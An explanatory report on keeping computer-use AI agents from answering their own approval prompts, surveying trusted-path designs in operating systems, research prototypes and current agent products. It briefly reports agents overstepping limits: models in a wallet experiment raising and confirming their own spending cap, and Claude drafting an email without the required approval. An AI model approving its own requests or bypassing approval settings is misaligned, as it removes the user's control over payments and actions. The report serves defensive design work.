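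*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) addresses that last problem for facts that an agent picks up in one session and acts on in another. Suppose the agent saves an account number from an email and uses it weeks later to pay someone. Under Louck's rule, the payment goes ahead only if two independent trusted sources confirm the number, such as the company's own register and the bank, or if the user freshly authorises that exact payment. Two copies of the same web page don't count as two sources. This rule roughly meets C5, because it stops outside data from driving an important action until someone trustworthy has vouched for it. But Louck assumes that the attacker doesn't control the channel through which the user gives her authorisation, and that assumption may not hold when the agent shares her laptop.

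### One person at one computer

An obvious objection to applying this to the bakery is that separation of duty comes from organisations with staff, while the owner works alone on her laptop and has no storekeeper or accountant.

Sandhu had already considered what happens when too few people are available. He lets a supervisor stand in for a clerk who is at lunch, provided the supervisor doesn't then approve the same voucher. If no other supervisor is around, a clerk can take over responsibility for the first step so the supervisor can approve the voucher. Without this flexibility, he warned, people would get around the controls to do their jobs. But his remedies all need at least one colleague.

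Some software makes this rule optional. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for managing the documents that AI agents rely on. In its governed mode, nobody can publish a version they wrote themselves. The system enforces this in the code that changes a document's status, so a faulty or altered user interface can't bypass the check. In its ungoverned mode, one author can write and publish in a single step. That may be acceptable for a person's own notes, but at the bakery it would let the agent both request and approve payments under the owner's name.

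The rule only has to stop the agent from both requesting and approving a payment, so the owner and the agent are the two parties it needs. The owner may order flour, take delivery and pay for it without asking anyone, because the money is hers. Sandhu's roles fit the two quite well, since a supervisor may do a clerk's work but not the reverse. Breckenridge and colleagues set up their analysis this way, treating the human and the agent-controlled computer as separate parties that a service has to tell apart.

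The owner also knows things that the agent doesn't. She can see whether the flour came, while the agent may have only an email as evidence that it did. If she looks at the shelf before she approves, her approval can provide some of the independent evidence of delivery that the storekeeper's entry provides in a larger company.

Calling the owner and the agent two principals doesn't separate them if the agent can act as the owner. In a company, a buyer who wanted to approve his own purchase would have to steal the accountant's password or win her cooperation. An agent may already have the owner's screen, open sessions and saved passwords, so it can request an action and approve it without the owner's knowledge. In the Circle wallet experiment, only the owner was supposed to confirm a higher spending cap, but most of the models requested an increase and confirmed it themselves at least once.

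A separate account for the agent helps only if the owner's approval depends on something the agent can't access. The owner can still undo this protection if she gets tired of being asked and gives the agent her code. The two are then colluding in Clark and Wilson's sense, and the agent can approve its own requests without violating the list of permissions.

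## How can a computer give its user a channel that programs cannot imitate?

The bakery owner needs a way to answer that her agent can't use, and she needs to know which program sent the request. Operating system designers worked on both problems long before agents existed, because any program can draw a fake login screen and keep the password someone types into it. In 1985 the US Department of Defense required a solution in its most secure computers, in a rating standard called the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria.

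The criteria call the solution a *trusted path*. It lets a person at a terminal communicate directly with the *trusted computing base*, the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the system's security rules. Only the person or the trusted computing base can activate the path, and untrusted software can't imitate it. "Untrusted" means outside the trusted computing base. On the owner's laptop, it would cover her email program, the harness and the agent, even if they behave well.

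A program that could activate the path could answer as though it were the owner, and if it could imitate the path, the owner might type her password into the fake, thinking it was the system.

The criteria sorted systems into classes and required a trusted path only in the higher ones. Class B2 required one for logging in. Class B3 required one whenever the user had to be sure of reaching the trusted computing base, and the path had to be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". Designers of B3 systems also had to keep the trusted computing base simple and exclude anything not needed for protection, so that evaluators could examine it thoroughly.

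### Trusted input and trusted display

Two computers can use cryptography to check each other's identity, but people can't do that in their heads. *Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction* (Langweg and Kristiansen, 2006) points out that a person relies on her computer to show her the right data and pass on what she types. An encrypted connection to her bank doesn't help if something on her laptop alters the payment before it is encrypted.

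The channel has to cover both input and output. It provides *trusted input* if the user can tell which program receives what she types and the program can verify where its input came from. It provides a *trusted display* if she can tell which program drew what she sees and the program can verify that she received it.

An approval needs a trusted display, so that the agent cannot write the text in the approval box, and trusted input, so that it cannot press Approve.

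If the user answers with a password or passcode, the channel must also hide it from other programs. A click on Approve contains no secret, so the system only has to verify that the user made it.

A system can sometimes work without fully protecting the keyboard. Langweg and Kristiansen cite a result that a trusted display plus a single bit of trusted input is equivalent to trusted input. For a payment, for example, the system collects the details through an ordinary keyboard, shows them on the trusted display, and asks for a yes or a no. If a program changed the account number, the user can see the wrong number and refuse. Only her final answer needs protected input, although she does have to compare the numbers. A protected keyboard without a trusted display isn't enough, because she can't be sure what she is agreeing to.

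### A key that clears the terminal

AIX, IBM's version of the Unix operating system, has a trusted path. According to IBM's *Trusted path, trusted shell, and Secure Attention Key*, the path is meant to prevent unauthorised programs from reading data from a user's terminal, for example while someone logs in or changes a password. The user opens it with a *secure attention key*, a key or sequence of keys that the system reserves for itself.

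For someone who has already logged in, IBM's *tsm Command* describes what follows:

1. The user presses Ctrl-X and then Ctrl-R.
2. The system ends every process that tries to use the terminal, except the program that manages the terminal and that program's siblings.
3. It resets the terminal to its initial state and marks it as trusted.
4. It starts the trusted shell, a program for entering commands.

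At the login screen, the same keys restart the login process, which lets a user detect a fake login screen. According to IBM's *Using the Secure Attention Key*, a user who presses the keys and gets a new login screen has a secure path. If the trusted shell opens instead, the screen she was looking at was an unauthorised program that might have been trying to steal her password. The trusted shell opens only for someone who has already logged in, so somebody left a program running in their own session that imitated the login screen. IBM advises her to find out who is using the terminal and then log off.

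The system responds to the keys by ending programs, including the fake, however perfectly it may have copied the real screen. A patent by Johri and Luckenbaugh, *Trusted path mechanism for an operating system*, calls the result a "non-forgeable and non-penetrable communication path". In their design, the trusted process that starts other processes on a Unix system waits for the old program to end. It then creates a new process, turns it into the trusted shell and changes the terminal's access settings so that the shell can use the terminal.

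According to IBM's *tsh Command*, the trusted shell runs only trusted programs, ignores user-defined command shortcuts, and prevents the user from changing the list of folders it searches for commands. These limits stop a program that ran earlier in the session from making a familiar command start something else. IBM recommends opening the trusted path before changing a password or using the root account, which has full control of the system.

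Pressing the secure attention key can end the work the user has open, so IBM tells people to use it with caution. An administrator has to enable it for each terminal, and IBM's *Configuring the Secure Attention Key* says that a terminal with no entry in the settings file doesn't have it. The user also has to remember to press it, because a fake login screen won't prompt them to.

The key guarantees the identity of the program at the other end. It doesn't help an ordinary application that needs an answer from its user. If the bakery's harness ran in such a terminal, pressing the key would close the approval box along with everything else.

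### Ctrl+Alt+Del

Windows also reserves a key sequence, but pressing it doesn't end the user's programs. Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon* explains that Winlogon, the part of Windows that handles signing in, registers Ctrl+Alt+Del when it starts, before any other application can claim the keys. It then creates three desktops, which are separate spaces with their own windows, and Windows shows one at a time. The user's applications run on one, the screen saver runs on another, and Winlogon keeps the third for signing in and other secure dialogs. When someone presses Ctrl+Alt+Del, Winlogon switches the screen to its own desktop, and the applications keep running out of sight.

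When Windows requires users to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before signing in, the password they then type goes to Windows and not to a look-alike. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* warns that without this requirement, an attacker can install a program that resembles the sign-in box and captures passwords. Microsoft still lets administrators drop the requirement, because pressing three keys at once is difficult for people with some physical impairments.

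Windows makes another exception for people who can't press the keys, with a function that lets software press them instead. According to Microsoft's *SendSAS function (sas.h)*, only a background service or a signed accessibility program installed in a protected folder can use this function, and only if the computer's policy allows it. By default, only accessibility programs already running on the secure desktop may simulate the keys, according to a copy of the policy text, *Disable or enable software Secure Attention Sequence*.

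On Windows, some software can activate the trusted path. This fits the 1985 definition only if those programs count as part of the trusted computing base, and each program an administrator adds to them is another that must work as intended.

Ctrl+Alt+Del protects a short list of tasks that Microsoft chose, such as signing in and changing a password. An ordinary application can't add its own question to the screen that these keys open. The bakery owner can be sure that Windows received her password in the morning, but the keys don't protect the approval box that appears at noon.

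### The Windows secure desktop

Windows also has to ask questions while people work. The best known comes from User Account Control, the feature that asks before a program gets administrator rights. According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, Windows gives an administrator two access tokens at sign-in, one with full rights and one without them. Her programs run with the weaker token. When a program needs the stronger one, the following happens:

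1. Windows checks who published the program, and whether the publisher signed it.
2. It switches the screen from the user's desktop to the secure desktop, which shows the user's own desktop dimmed in the background.
3. It shows a prompt, grey for Windows' own tools and programs from verified publishers, yellow for those it doesn't trust.
4. The user has to choose Yes or No before she can do anything else.
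5. Windows switches back to her desktop.

Microsoft's *User Account Control* page on this setting explains that only trusted system processes can run on the secure desktop, and nothing runs there with the user's own rights. On an ordinary desktop, a program could draw a false prompt or mislead the user about where the mouse pointer is. The secure desktop guards both the display and the input against these attacks.

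A program can still imitate the appearance of the secure desktop, as Microsoft acknowledges. If the user clicks Yes on the imitation, the program gains nothing, because the click doesn't answer a real Windows prompt. An imitation that asks for a password might collect it, but Microsoft says that even then the program doesn't gain administrator rights, and that other protections limit what it can do with the password. This is a reason to ask for approval with a simple Yes that counts only in the system's own prompt, rather than with a secret that the user could be tricked into typing elsewhere.

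Windows enforces the separation even in Remote Assistance, which lets a helper see and control someone's screen over the internet. When a prompt appears on the secure desktop, Windows pauses the helper's session, and only the person at the computer can answer. A computer-use agent is in much the same position as the helper. Microsoft's *User Account Control* page on accessibility programs describes a setting that sends the prompts to the ordinary desktop instead, so that a remote administrator can respond. The setting is off by default, and Microsoft recommends leaving it off because turning it on makes it easier for a malicious program to intercept what passes between the prompt and the user.

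Users and administrators can weaken these protections. If an administrator moves the User Account Control slider to "Never notify", Windows approves every request from administrators' programs without showing a prompt. Even with prompts on, Windows asks only whether a program may have administrator rights. It doesn't list what the program will do with those rights, and any other program it starts inherits them. Paying the flour mill doesn't need administrator rights, so the owner's agent could pay a hundred invoices and she would never see the secure desktop.

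### Privilege levels between windows

The secure desktop protects a prompt for the few seconds it is open. Windows also has a permanent barrier between programs, called User Interface Privilege Isolation, which arrived with Windows Vista. Vista ran programs at three levels of privilege, according to Microsoft's *What is User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) on Vista*. A window can interact with windows at its own level or below, but not above. Internet Explorer ran at the lowest level so that a web page that took over the browser couldn't use it to operate programs at higher levels.

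The barrier was a response to how Windows delivers input. Programs on the same desktop receive key presses and clicks as messages, which other programs can also send. Langweg and Kristiansen, writing about Windows XP, describe this as a weakness by design, because Windows was built on the assumption that programs sharing a desktop would cooperate. The barrier stops a program from sending most messages to one with higher privileges unless the receiving program allows them.

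The same rule applies to simulated keystrokes and mouse clicks. According to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*, a program may send them only to applications at an equal or lower level. If Windows blocks the attempt, the program gets no indication that the barrier was the cause.

Accessibility software also needs an exemption, because someone who works by voice may have to operate a program with administrator rights. Windows exempts only programs that have a valid digital signature and sit in a folder that only administrators can change. *Why is it so hard to write a program* (Microsoft, 2012) attributes these requirements to what an attacker would gain: "The more valuable the target, the more substantial the security measures." *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes a newer feature called Administrator protection, which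 is meant to strengthen the division between administrators' programs and ordinary ones.

None of this separates programs that run at the same level. Windows starts nearly everything with the user's ordinary rights, so her email program, her word processor, the harness and any window the harness opens will usually share a level. A stronger boundary around administrator rights won't change that. Langweg and Kristiansen mention that an application can create its own desktop if it needs an interface that other programs can't disturb, but developers find separate desktops cumbersome, so most software stays on the shared one.

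### macOS and the permission to click

Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* says that when a third-party app tries to control the Mac through accessibility features, the user gets an alert and must grant that app permission in the Privacy & Security settings. Apple advises granting this permission only to apps the user knows and trusts, because it also gives them access to her contacts, calendar and other information.

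macOS has several related permissions. In a developer forum thread, *Clipboard manager rejected under Guideline 2.4.5 for using CGEvent.post*, an Apple support engineer distinguishes the privilege to generate input events from the privilege to listen to them. Since 2019 an app has also needed the user's confirmation to record the screen or monitor the keyboard, according to WWDC Notes' *Advances in macOS Security*. The owner could therefore let an app watch her screen without letting it click.

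In a talk at its 2018 developer conference, Apple explained that much of the security of macOS depends on the user's decisions, so the system has to distinguish those decisions from "software driving the UI on their behalf" (transcript published by Nonstrict). Apple had already changed some of the system's authorisation dialogs to detect and block clicks generated by software. A program with permission to click could then operate the user's other apps, but it could not use those dialogs to grant itself more permissions.

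This is close to what an approval gate for agents needs, and Apple described it years before computer-use agents existed. But the protection Apple described covers only the system's own dialogs. Elsewhere, macOS has only an on/off setting for each app that determines whether it may control the computer. An agent that works by clicking needs this setting on, which allows it to approve an invoice as well as open one.

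### Wayland and X11

Linux desktops have been moving from the X11 display system to a newer one called Wayland. X11 dates from 1987 and generally trusts every program connected to the screen. One program can normally read another's window, follow the keys the user types there, and generate clicks and keystrokes that seem to come from the mouse and keyboard. Langweg and Kristiansen mention the radical remedy of disabling the function that X programs use to send each other events, but they note that training software and small helper programs may depend on controlling other applications.

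Wayland puts one program, the compositor, between all the others and the hardware. The compositor draws the screen and decides which window receives each key press and click. A program gets keystrokes only while its window has focus. Wayland's core protocol gives programs no way to read another program's window or send input to it, so an ordinary Wayland application can't see or click another program's approval box.

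People still need screenshots, remote control and accessibility tools, so compositors provide extra features to support them. On the major desktops, a program usually has to go through a portal, a system service that asks for the user's permission before it shares the screen or lets the program control the desktop. Compositors vary in strictness, and some have let any program use these features without asking the user. Old X11 programs run on Wayland desktops through a compatibility layer, where they can generally still observe one another.

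Wayland separates programs more strongly than Windows does, because it separates even those with the same privileges. But this protection doesn't apply where the user grants an exception, and a computer-use agent needs one to work. If the user lets an agent control the desktop, the compositor passes the agent's clicks to whatever window is under the pointer.

### When the click is the permission

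Permission prompts from the operating system interrupt users, and they cover a permission in general when the user has something specific in mind. In 2012 Franziska Roesner and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research proposed an alternative, *user-driven access control*, in which a user's ordinary action in an application also grants the permission it requires.

In the researchers' design, an app that uses the camera leaves a space in its window, and the operating system fills it with its own camera button, a type of control they call an access control gadget. The system keeps the app from covering the button or changing how it looks, and checks that each click came from the user. When she clicks, the system component in charge of the camera gives the app access, for instance for one photo. She sees no separate prompt, because pressing the button already shows that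 she wants a picture. The app can't press the button itself, so it can't get a photo she didn't ask for.

Desktop systems already do this for files. In the 2018 talk, Apple's engineers distinguished consent, which the user gives in an authorisation dialog, from intent, which the system infers when she picks a file in an open or save dialog or drags it into a window. A restricted app on a Mac can't read her documents at will. The system shows her the file list, and picking the mill's invoice gives the app access to it.

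User-driven access control needs both halves of the trusted path for a single button. The button must be visible and genuine, and the system must recognise a real click. This requires a trustworthy operating system that can tell the user's input from a program's. A computer-use agent makes this distinction harder, because the user has deliberately given it control of the mouse. If the system counted the agent's clicks as the user's, the agent could grant permissions just by working normally.

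The method also suits some permissions better than others. A camera button means much the same in every app, so the system can draw it without information about the app's purpose. A button for "Pay the flour mill $1,240" has to specify the payee, the account and the amount, and an operating system doesn't normally have any of these details. The app also can't alter the system's button, but it can surround it with text that misleads users about why they should press it.

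### An application that builds its own channel

Langweg and Kristiansen tried to give an ordinary application a trusted path without administrator rights or changes to Windows. They had online banking, electronic signatures and online voting in mind, and built a prototype for Windows XP. For a bank payment, their method goes roughly like this:

1. The user enters the payment in a program that the bank has sent to her browser, and the program passes it on.
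2. The bank stores the details and returns them with a random value.
3. The program takes over the whole screen and shows the details, the random value and a moving image that she and the bank agreed on when she registered.
4. If the details and the image are right, she finds the one-time number that belongs to the random value, for example on a list from the bank, and types it in. If anything is wrong, she ends the session.

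The image shows her that the screen is genuine, because only the bank's program is supposed to have it. The one-time number shows the bank that she has agreed. Langweg and Kristiansen don't claim to stop other software from simulating her typing, but simulated typing has no effect on the payment as long as only she can look up the number. An agent couldn't reach a printed list, but it might be able to read a photo of that list saved on the laptop.

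The display half is weaker. The paper acknowledges that screen-capture software could read the protected picture in some circumstances, and an imitator could then use the copy. The method also assumes that no malicious program has administrator rights and that Windows itself is intact. The paper counts 112 Windows files that the method depends on for the browser and 104 for the graphics system. Windows protected all of them against changes by ordinary programs, but that is still a lot of software to trust for a single approval.

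### Taking the operating system out of the trusted base

Every channel described so far relies on the operating system, so an attacker or agent that gains control of the system can draw any prompt and produce any click. Windows and Linux each have tens of millions of lines of code, which is hard to reconcile with the 1985 advice to keep the trusted computing base simple.

In *Building Verifiable Trusted Path on Commodity x86 Computers* (2012), Zongwei Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University put a small hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system, on an ordinary PC. Most of the time, the operating system works as usual. When a security-sensitive program needs to communicate with the user, the hypervisor temporarily transfers control of the keyboard and display from the operating system to that program.

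Keeping the operating system away from a device is hard because it can reach the device in several ways. The hypervisor has to block direct commands to the device and access to the memory through which it communicates, including writes from other devices. It also has to prevent the operating system from reconfiguring another device to intercept the traffic, or from sending the program false signals that a key has been pressed. The program includes its own small drivers, so it doesn't need the operating system's. When the program finishes, the hypervisor returns the devices to the operating system.

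The user still has to know that the path has been set up. A compromised operating system could draw a convincing copy of the protected screen, just as the fake login program did on AIX. Zhou and colleagues therefore give her a simple hand-held device that checks signed evidence from a security chip in the computer. The evidence shows which hypervisor and which program are running and how they have set up the path. The device contains no secrets, so a thief couldn't use it to impersonate her. The device makes the path "verifiable", and the part of the display she relies on most is no longer on the computer.

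The trusted software in this design has thousands of lines of code, compared with the millions in an operating system, so people can realistically inspect it. The team kept it small partly by choosing simple devices. A keyboard needs little code, but a modern graphics processor needs so much that including a full graphics driver in the trusted base would undo much of the reduction in size. In 2015, Miao Yu, Virgil Gligor and Zhou returned to this problem with a trusted display that lets a protected program share a modern graphics processor with an untrusted operating system. Its code is about a hundredth of the size of similar services that virtualise the whole processor.

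The hypervisor design also depends on the user owning the checking device and looking at it each time, and on the processor and security chip working correctly. The operating system can still block the trusted screen, or crash before it appears. That failure is tolerable for an approval gate, because the payment just waits.

Both systems were research prototypes, and a bakery owner can't switch on such a path in her laptop's settings. Langweg and Kristiansen had already noted that a separate device with its own display and buttons often solves the problem, but costs extra and is slow to distribute to many users. Many people now carry a phone that can serve as a second screen, and some phones can show a confirmation that the phone's main operating system can't alter.

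### Protected prompts, ordinary approval boxes

On a standard computer, then, the operating system protects its own prompts much better than those of other programs. The approval box for the flour mill's payment usually lacks this stronger protection, because the harness, which runs with the owner's rights, draws it in an ordinary window, a web page or a terminal.

On Windows, the approval window would normally run at the same privilege level as the software that clicks for the agent, so privilege isolation wouldn't stop that software from clicking in it. On a Mac, the owner has to give the software permission to control the computer before it can click anything, and on Wayland she grants it similar access to the desktop. Each system would still stop the agent from clicking through some of the system's own security prompts. If the agent tried to install a printer driver, for example, Windows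 would by default ask for approval on a separate desktop that the agent can neither see nor click. But if the agent tried to pay a stranger $1,240, the only request for approval might appear in an ordinary window that the agent can read and operate.

Roesner's gadgets would have let applications use a button owned by the system, but desktop systems provide nothing comparable for an agent's payments. The harness therefore has to keep the agent away from the approval box.

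## How do current products keep an agent away from its own prompts?

Product makers mostly keep an agent away from its own prompts by limiting which windows it can see and click. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot are programming agents that can also operate desktop apps, and each asks the user before it takes control of an app. Codex and Claude Code also have special rules for the windows where their own requests appear.

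OpenAI brought computer use to Codex on the Mac in April 2026 and on Windows at the end of May, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows*. GitHub released a public preview of computer use for Copilot on both systems on 1 October (GitHub, 2026). Copilot users can choose apps to always allow, and can review or reset that list. An organisation can also turn computer use off entirely.

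### Which windows the agent may touch

Codex can't operate terminal apps or Codex itself because, according to OpenAI's guide to the feature, automating them "could bypass Codex security policies". Codex also can't log in as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts. If the bakery owner's harness were Codex, the approval box for the flour mill's payment would appear in a window that the agent's screen tool isn't allowed to operate.

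Claude Code runs in a terminal, so its requests appear there. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, when Claude first needs an app, a prompt lists the apps it wants to control, any extra permissions such as clipboard access, and the number of other apps that Claude Code will hide while Claude works. The user allows this for the session or denies it. The terminal stays visible to the user, but Claude Code leaves it out of the screenshots, so the model can't read the prompt from them.

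The user can stop Claude at any time by pressing Esc. Claude Code intercepts that key press before any other program gets it, so an attacker can't use hidden instructions to make Claude dismiss a dialog with Esc.

| Rule | Codex, June 2026 | Claude Code, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting approval of an app | Yes, if the user picks "Always allow" | No, approval ends with the session |
| Terminal apps | No control | Clicks only, after a warning |
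| Browsers | Control, including pages where the user is signed in | Viewing only |
| The agent's own window | No control | Missing from screenshots |
| System settings | No approving of security and privacy prompts | Control, after a warning |

OpenAI doesn't let its agent use terminals at all. Anthropic lets the user decide, but first warns her that approving a terminal is "equivalent to shell access", meaning that Claude could run any command. Even if she approves one, the click-only limit keeps Claude from typing into it, and people normally answer terminal prompts by typing.

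Codex and Claude Code enforce most of these rules themselves. The harness can refuse any screenshot or click that the model requests, even if an attacker has tricked the model. macOS adds only its broader permissions to record the screen and control other apps. In Claude Code, the user grants the screen-recording permission to the terminal app, and macOS doesn't enforce the rule that Claude can view browsers but not control them. OpenAI doesn't explain whether Codex or macOS stops the agent from approving system prompts. Both might, since Apple has blocked software-generated clicks in some of its own dialogs for years.

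The agent therefore can't change these rules with its screen tool. But the harness runs in the owner's account, and the agent usually also has a tool that runs commands. It might be able to interfere with the harness, depending on what those commands are allowed to do.

### Limits on commands

OpenAI applies a sandbox and an approval policy to the commands that Codex runs. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default and the agent can typically change only the folder it is working in.

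The operating system enforces the user's limits on files and the network. When Codex runs a command, the system starts it with reduced permissions, and every program that the command starts inherits them. macOS and Linux have suitable tools built in, but OpenAI had to build more of the sandbox itself on Windows. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, November 2026) describes all three versions. As long as the sandbox works, a command inside it can't reach the part of the system that enforces it, or change the harness's settings if those are stored outside the sandbox.

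Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but the user has to turn it on. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the working folder. Anthropic points out that this boundary is only a prompt, so without the sandbox, a command that the user approves can still write anywhere her account can.

Neither sandbox restricts the screen tool, which OpenAI warns can affect apps and settings outside the project. If the owner lets her agent control her email program, the program sends the agent's messages with its own permissions, and the command sandbox can't block them.

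### A separate account for the agent

In late 2025, Microsoft began previewing *agent workspace*, a Windows feature meant to separate the agent from the user. The agent works in its own Windows session, under its own account, while the user keeps working in her own session. Microsoft described the feature at the time as experimental and off by default, and said that only an administrator could turn it on. The agent's account had limited rights, and the user could give it access to common folders such as Documents and Downloads.

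A separate Windows account gives the agent its own identity, so Windows can record whether the agent or its owner opened a file. The agent also has its own desktop session, and a program in one session can't ordinarily see windows in another or send clicks to them. If the approval box opens on the owner's desktop, the agent can't press its buttons. Windows enforces this separation, and the agent can't change it without administrator rights.

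The separation doesn't cover what the owner brings into the workspace, such as a signed-in session at her bank. This protection also applies only if the agent's maker builds it to run in a workspace. According to jxnl.co's *three ways codex can use a computer* (June 2026), Codex took over the desktop the user was working on in Windows, but could work in the background on a Mac.

### Approving from a phone, and working behind a lock screen

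Another way to keep the agent away from the approval button is to put it on a different device. Since May 2026, Codex users have been able to approve commands in the ChatGPT app on their phones, as OpenAI announced in *work with codex from anywhere*. To connect the phone to the computer, the user scans a code on the computer's screen and signs in to the same account on the phone, with a second proof of identity if the account requires one. OpenAI's *Remote connections* explains that the phone sends instructions and approvals through a relay, while the files, logins and programs stay on the computer. Each phone must pair separately with each computer it controls, according to *Codex Remote GA* (2026), a blog post about the finished version released in June.

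The bakery owner could then approve the payment from behind the counter, on a device where the agent isn't running. This is an improvement, but it secures only part of the approval channel. OpenAI presented the phone as an additional place to answer and didn't describe a way to make it the only one. The harness on the laptop still receives the answer and acts on it. Anthropic's Remote Control works in much the same way, connecting a web page to a Claude Code process on the user's machine.

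An agent can sometimes reach the user's phone, too. jxnl.co lists Apple's iPhone Mirroring among the programs that Codex can operate. The app shows an iPhone on a Mac and lets the user control it from there. A user who wants the phone to remain a separate device would need to keep the agent from using that app.

Remote approval is more useful if the agent can keep working while its owner is away, and her Mac will probably have locked itself by then. OpenAI announced a solution on 21 May, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). OpenAI's guide from that month describes how this *locked use* works:

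1. The user turns the feature on, and Codex installs a plug-in that takes part in unlocking the Mac.
2. When a task from her phone needs an app, Codex checks that the attempt to unlock belongs to an active, trusted task.
3. It unlocks the Mac for a short time and covers every display.
4. If it detects someone using the keyboard or mouse, it locks the Mac again and won't unlock it automatically until the user has done so herself.

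OpenAI says that other apps and processes can't use the plug-in to unlock the Mac. These safeguards protect the Mac from people who walk past it. They don't limit what the agent does in the apps the owner has allowed, and Codex itself decides whether to trust the task. The plug-in runs as part of the Mac's own unlocking process, but the harness decides whether to trigger it.

### How browsers mark scripted clicks

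Many approval boxes are web pages, and browsers provide a small protection for them. When someone clicks a button, the browser creates a record called an event and passes it to the page. A script in the page can also create a click event. Each event has a property called `isTrusted`, which the browser sets to true if it produced the event in response to input and false if a script made it. Scripts can't change this value, so an approval page can check it and ignore clicks that came from a script.

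The browser sets the mark, but the page has to check it. The check helps stop a malicious script in the page from triggering the Approve button without any mouse input.

`isTrusted` indicates how a click entered the browser, not whether a person made it. A computer-use agent's clicks arrive through the operating system, so the browser marks them as trusted. It does the same for clicks from accessibility software, which some people depend on, and for clicks that browsers generate for automated testing. The browser therefore doesn't have the information a page would need to accept only clicks proven to come from a human.

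### When the gate doesn't ask

Protecting an approval prompt doesn't help if the prompt never appears. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed systems with five commercial products: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. In late May and early June 2026, they gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the study and the desktop agents access to a folder. They tried each permission setting, then withdrew the access and checked that it was gone.

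Claude offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With email drafts set to "Needs approval", Claude created one without asking. A log in the browser recorded that the action needed no approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft email is fairly harmless, but a user who wanted to confirm every draft had no setting that guaranteed it, because the only stricter one blocked the tool entirely.

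If the user returned to an old Claude Cowork session, it still had access to any folder it had been given, and there appeared to be no way to withdraw that access within the app. Codex was more open about its automatic reviewer, which was off by default, although the user couldn't turn it on for only some tools.

Twelve of the 21 proposed systems enforced their rules predictably, either with ordinary code or by asking the user. None came with a proof that the enforcing code was correct, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Most treated the agent as well-meaning but fallible.

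Michael and Roesner rank enforcement methods by how much control they give the user, with asking her about each action at the top. The ranking depends on the user being the one who answers. They sort systems by whether a person, fixed code or an AI does the checking, but not by whether the agent can reach the checker, so a prompt on the agent's own desktop and one on a separate device would count as the same kind of enforcement.

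In their test, ChatGPT asked for approval before every action covered by a permission in chat mode, but in agent mode it operated a browser on a remote computer that had no permission settings, and it opened Gmail freely.

### Other routes to the same effect

The bakery's agent might be able to pay the mill through the bank's website, a direct connection to the bank, or a script. A rule about the website's Pay button wouldn't cover the other two. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem. In its main example, an agent has permission to share one specific code repository. A guard covers the on-screen dialog, but a command that makes the same change goes through code that nobody registered with the guard.

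Some restrictions in current products block one way of taking an action but leave another available. Claude's screen tool can view browsers but not control them, so Claude uses Anthropic's Chrome extension for browser work if the user has set it up. The screen tool also can't type into a terminal window, but Claude has a separate tool for running commands. Moving the work to these other tools is sensible because they have their own checks, but Claude can still take the action. Anthropic similarly notes that a rule forbidding a particular command matches the command as written, so a user who wants to limit network access however the agent attempts it should use the sandbox.

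Zhu and Wang start from a list of every *route*, meaning each concrete way to cause an effect, and every *sink*, the place where the effect becomes permanent, such as the bank's ledger. They then require a checkpoint on every path between the two. For each route on the list and each path π from its starting point to its sink:

V(π) ∩ Cut ≠ ∅

V(π) is the set of points along the path, and Cut is the set of checkpoints. The formula means that every listed path passes through at least one checkpoint.

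The system then checks each action twice. First, trusted code translates the click, command or message into a standard description of its effect, including the actor, the change, the recipient and any amount. The system applies the same policy to this description whichever form the action took, and issues a single-use ticket if the policy allows it. Just before the action takes effect, the system translates it again and checks that neither the action nor the circumstances have changed. It reports success only if the sink, the component that carries out the action, returns a matching receipt. If the receipt is missing, the system reports the outcome as unknown, because the action may still have taken effect.

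The ticket is valid for one route only. If the agent gets a ticket for the website and presents it on the command line, the system cancels it and the agent has to start again. This applies even when the policy would approve both routes, because they may fill in missing details differently. For example, a payment might go out on Friday by default through the website but today through a script.

The policy's decisions also depend on what the agent has already done. An agent might have permission to read a confidential file and to email someone outside the company. Each action is acceptable on its own, but together they can disclose the file, even if the agent reads it through one interface and sends it through another.

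Zhu and Wang prove, under nine stated assumptions, that an agent can't get a forbidden effect accepted by switching to another listed route. Their reference version has 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, for 60 routes in total. They ran 1,732 scenarios on each of two versions of the software. Of the 3,464 runs, the system carried out the action in 960, refused it in 2,312, and carried it out after a fresh ticket in 192. They also introduced 24 faults into the list of routes and 720 into the translation code, and their checks caught all of them.

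These results are good evidence that the protocol does what its design requires, but they come from a model system, not a product in use. The first assumption is the hardest to meet on a personal computer, because the list has to match the real routes exactly. A company might manage that for a single application. The bakery owner's laptop has a browser, an email program, a command line and whatever else she has installed, and each update can add a route. The proof also requires that the agent can't tamper with the code that issues and checks the tickets, which is hard to guarantee if that code runs in the owner's account.

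### Are layered restrictions enough?

The makers of Codex argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) that constant approval requests push users towards Full Access mode, which has no enforced limits. Their alternative keeps the sandbox and has a second AI agent review any action that would go beyond it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer requests for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

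A user who gets three requests can think about each one, which is hardly possible with 720. The layers also cover different dangers. The sandbox limits the damage from a bad command, the app rules keep the agent out of unrelated windows, and the reviewer may catch an action that both of them allow. OpenAI runs its own persistent agents with several such measures, including a separate identity for each agent. This arrangement is reasonable for someone who edits code and can undo a mistake. It also works well when an agent mistakes an approval box for another window, because the screen tool won't click there.

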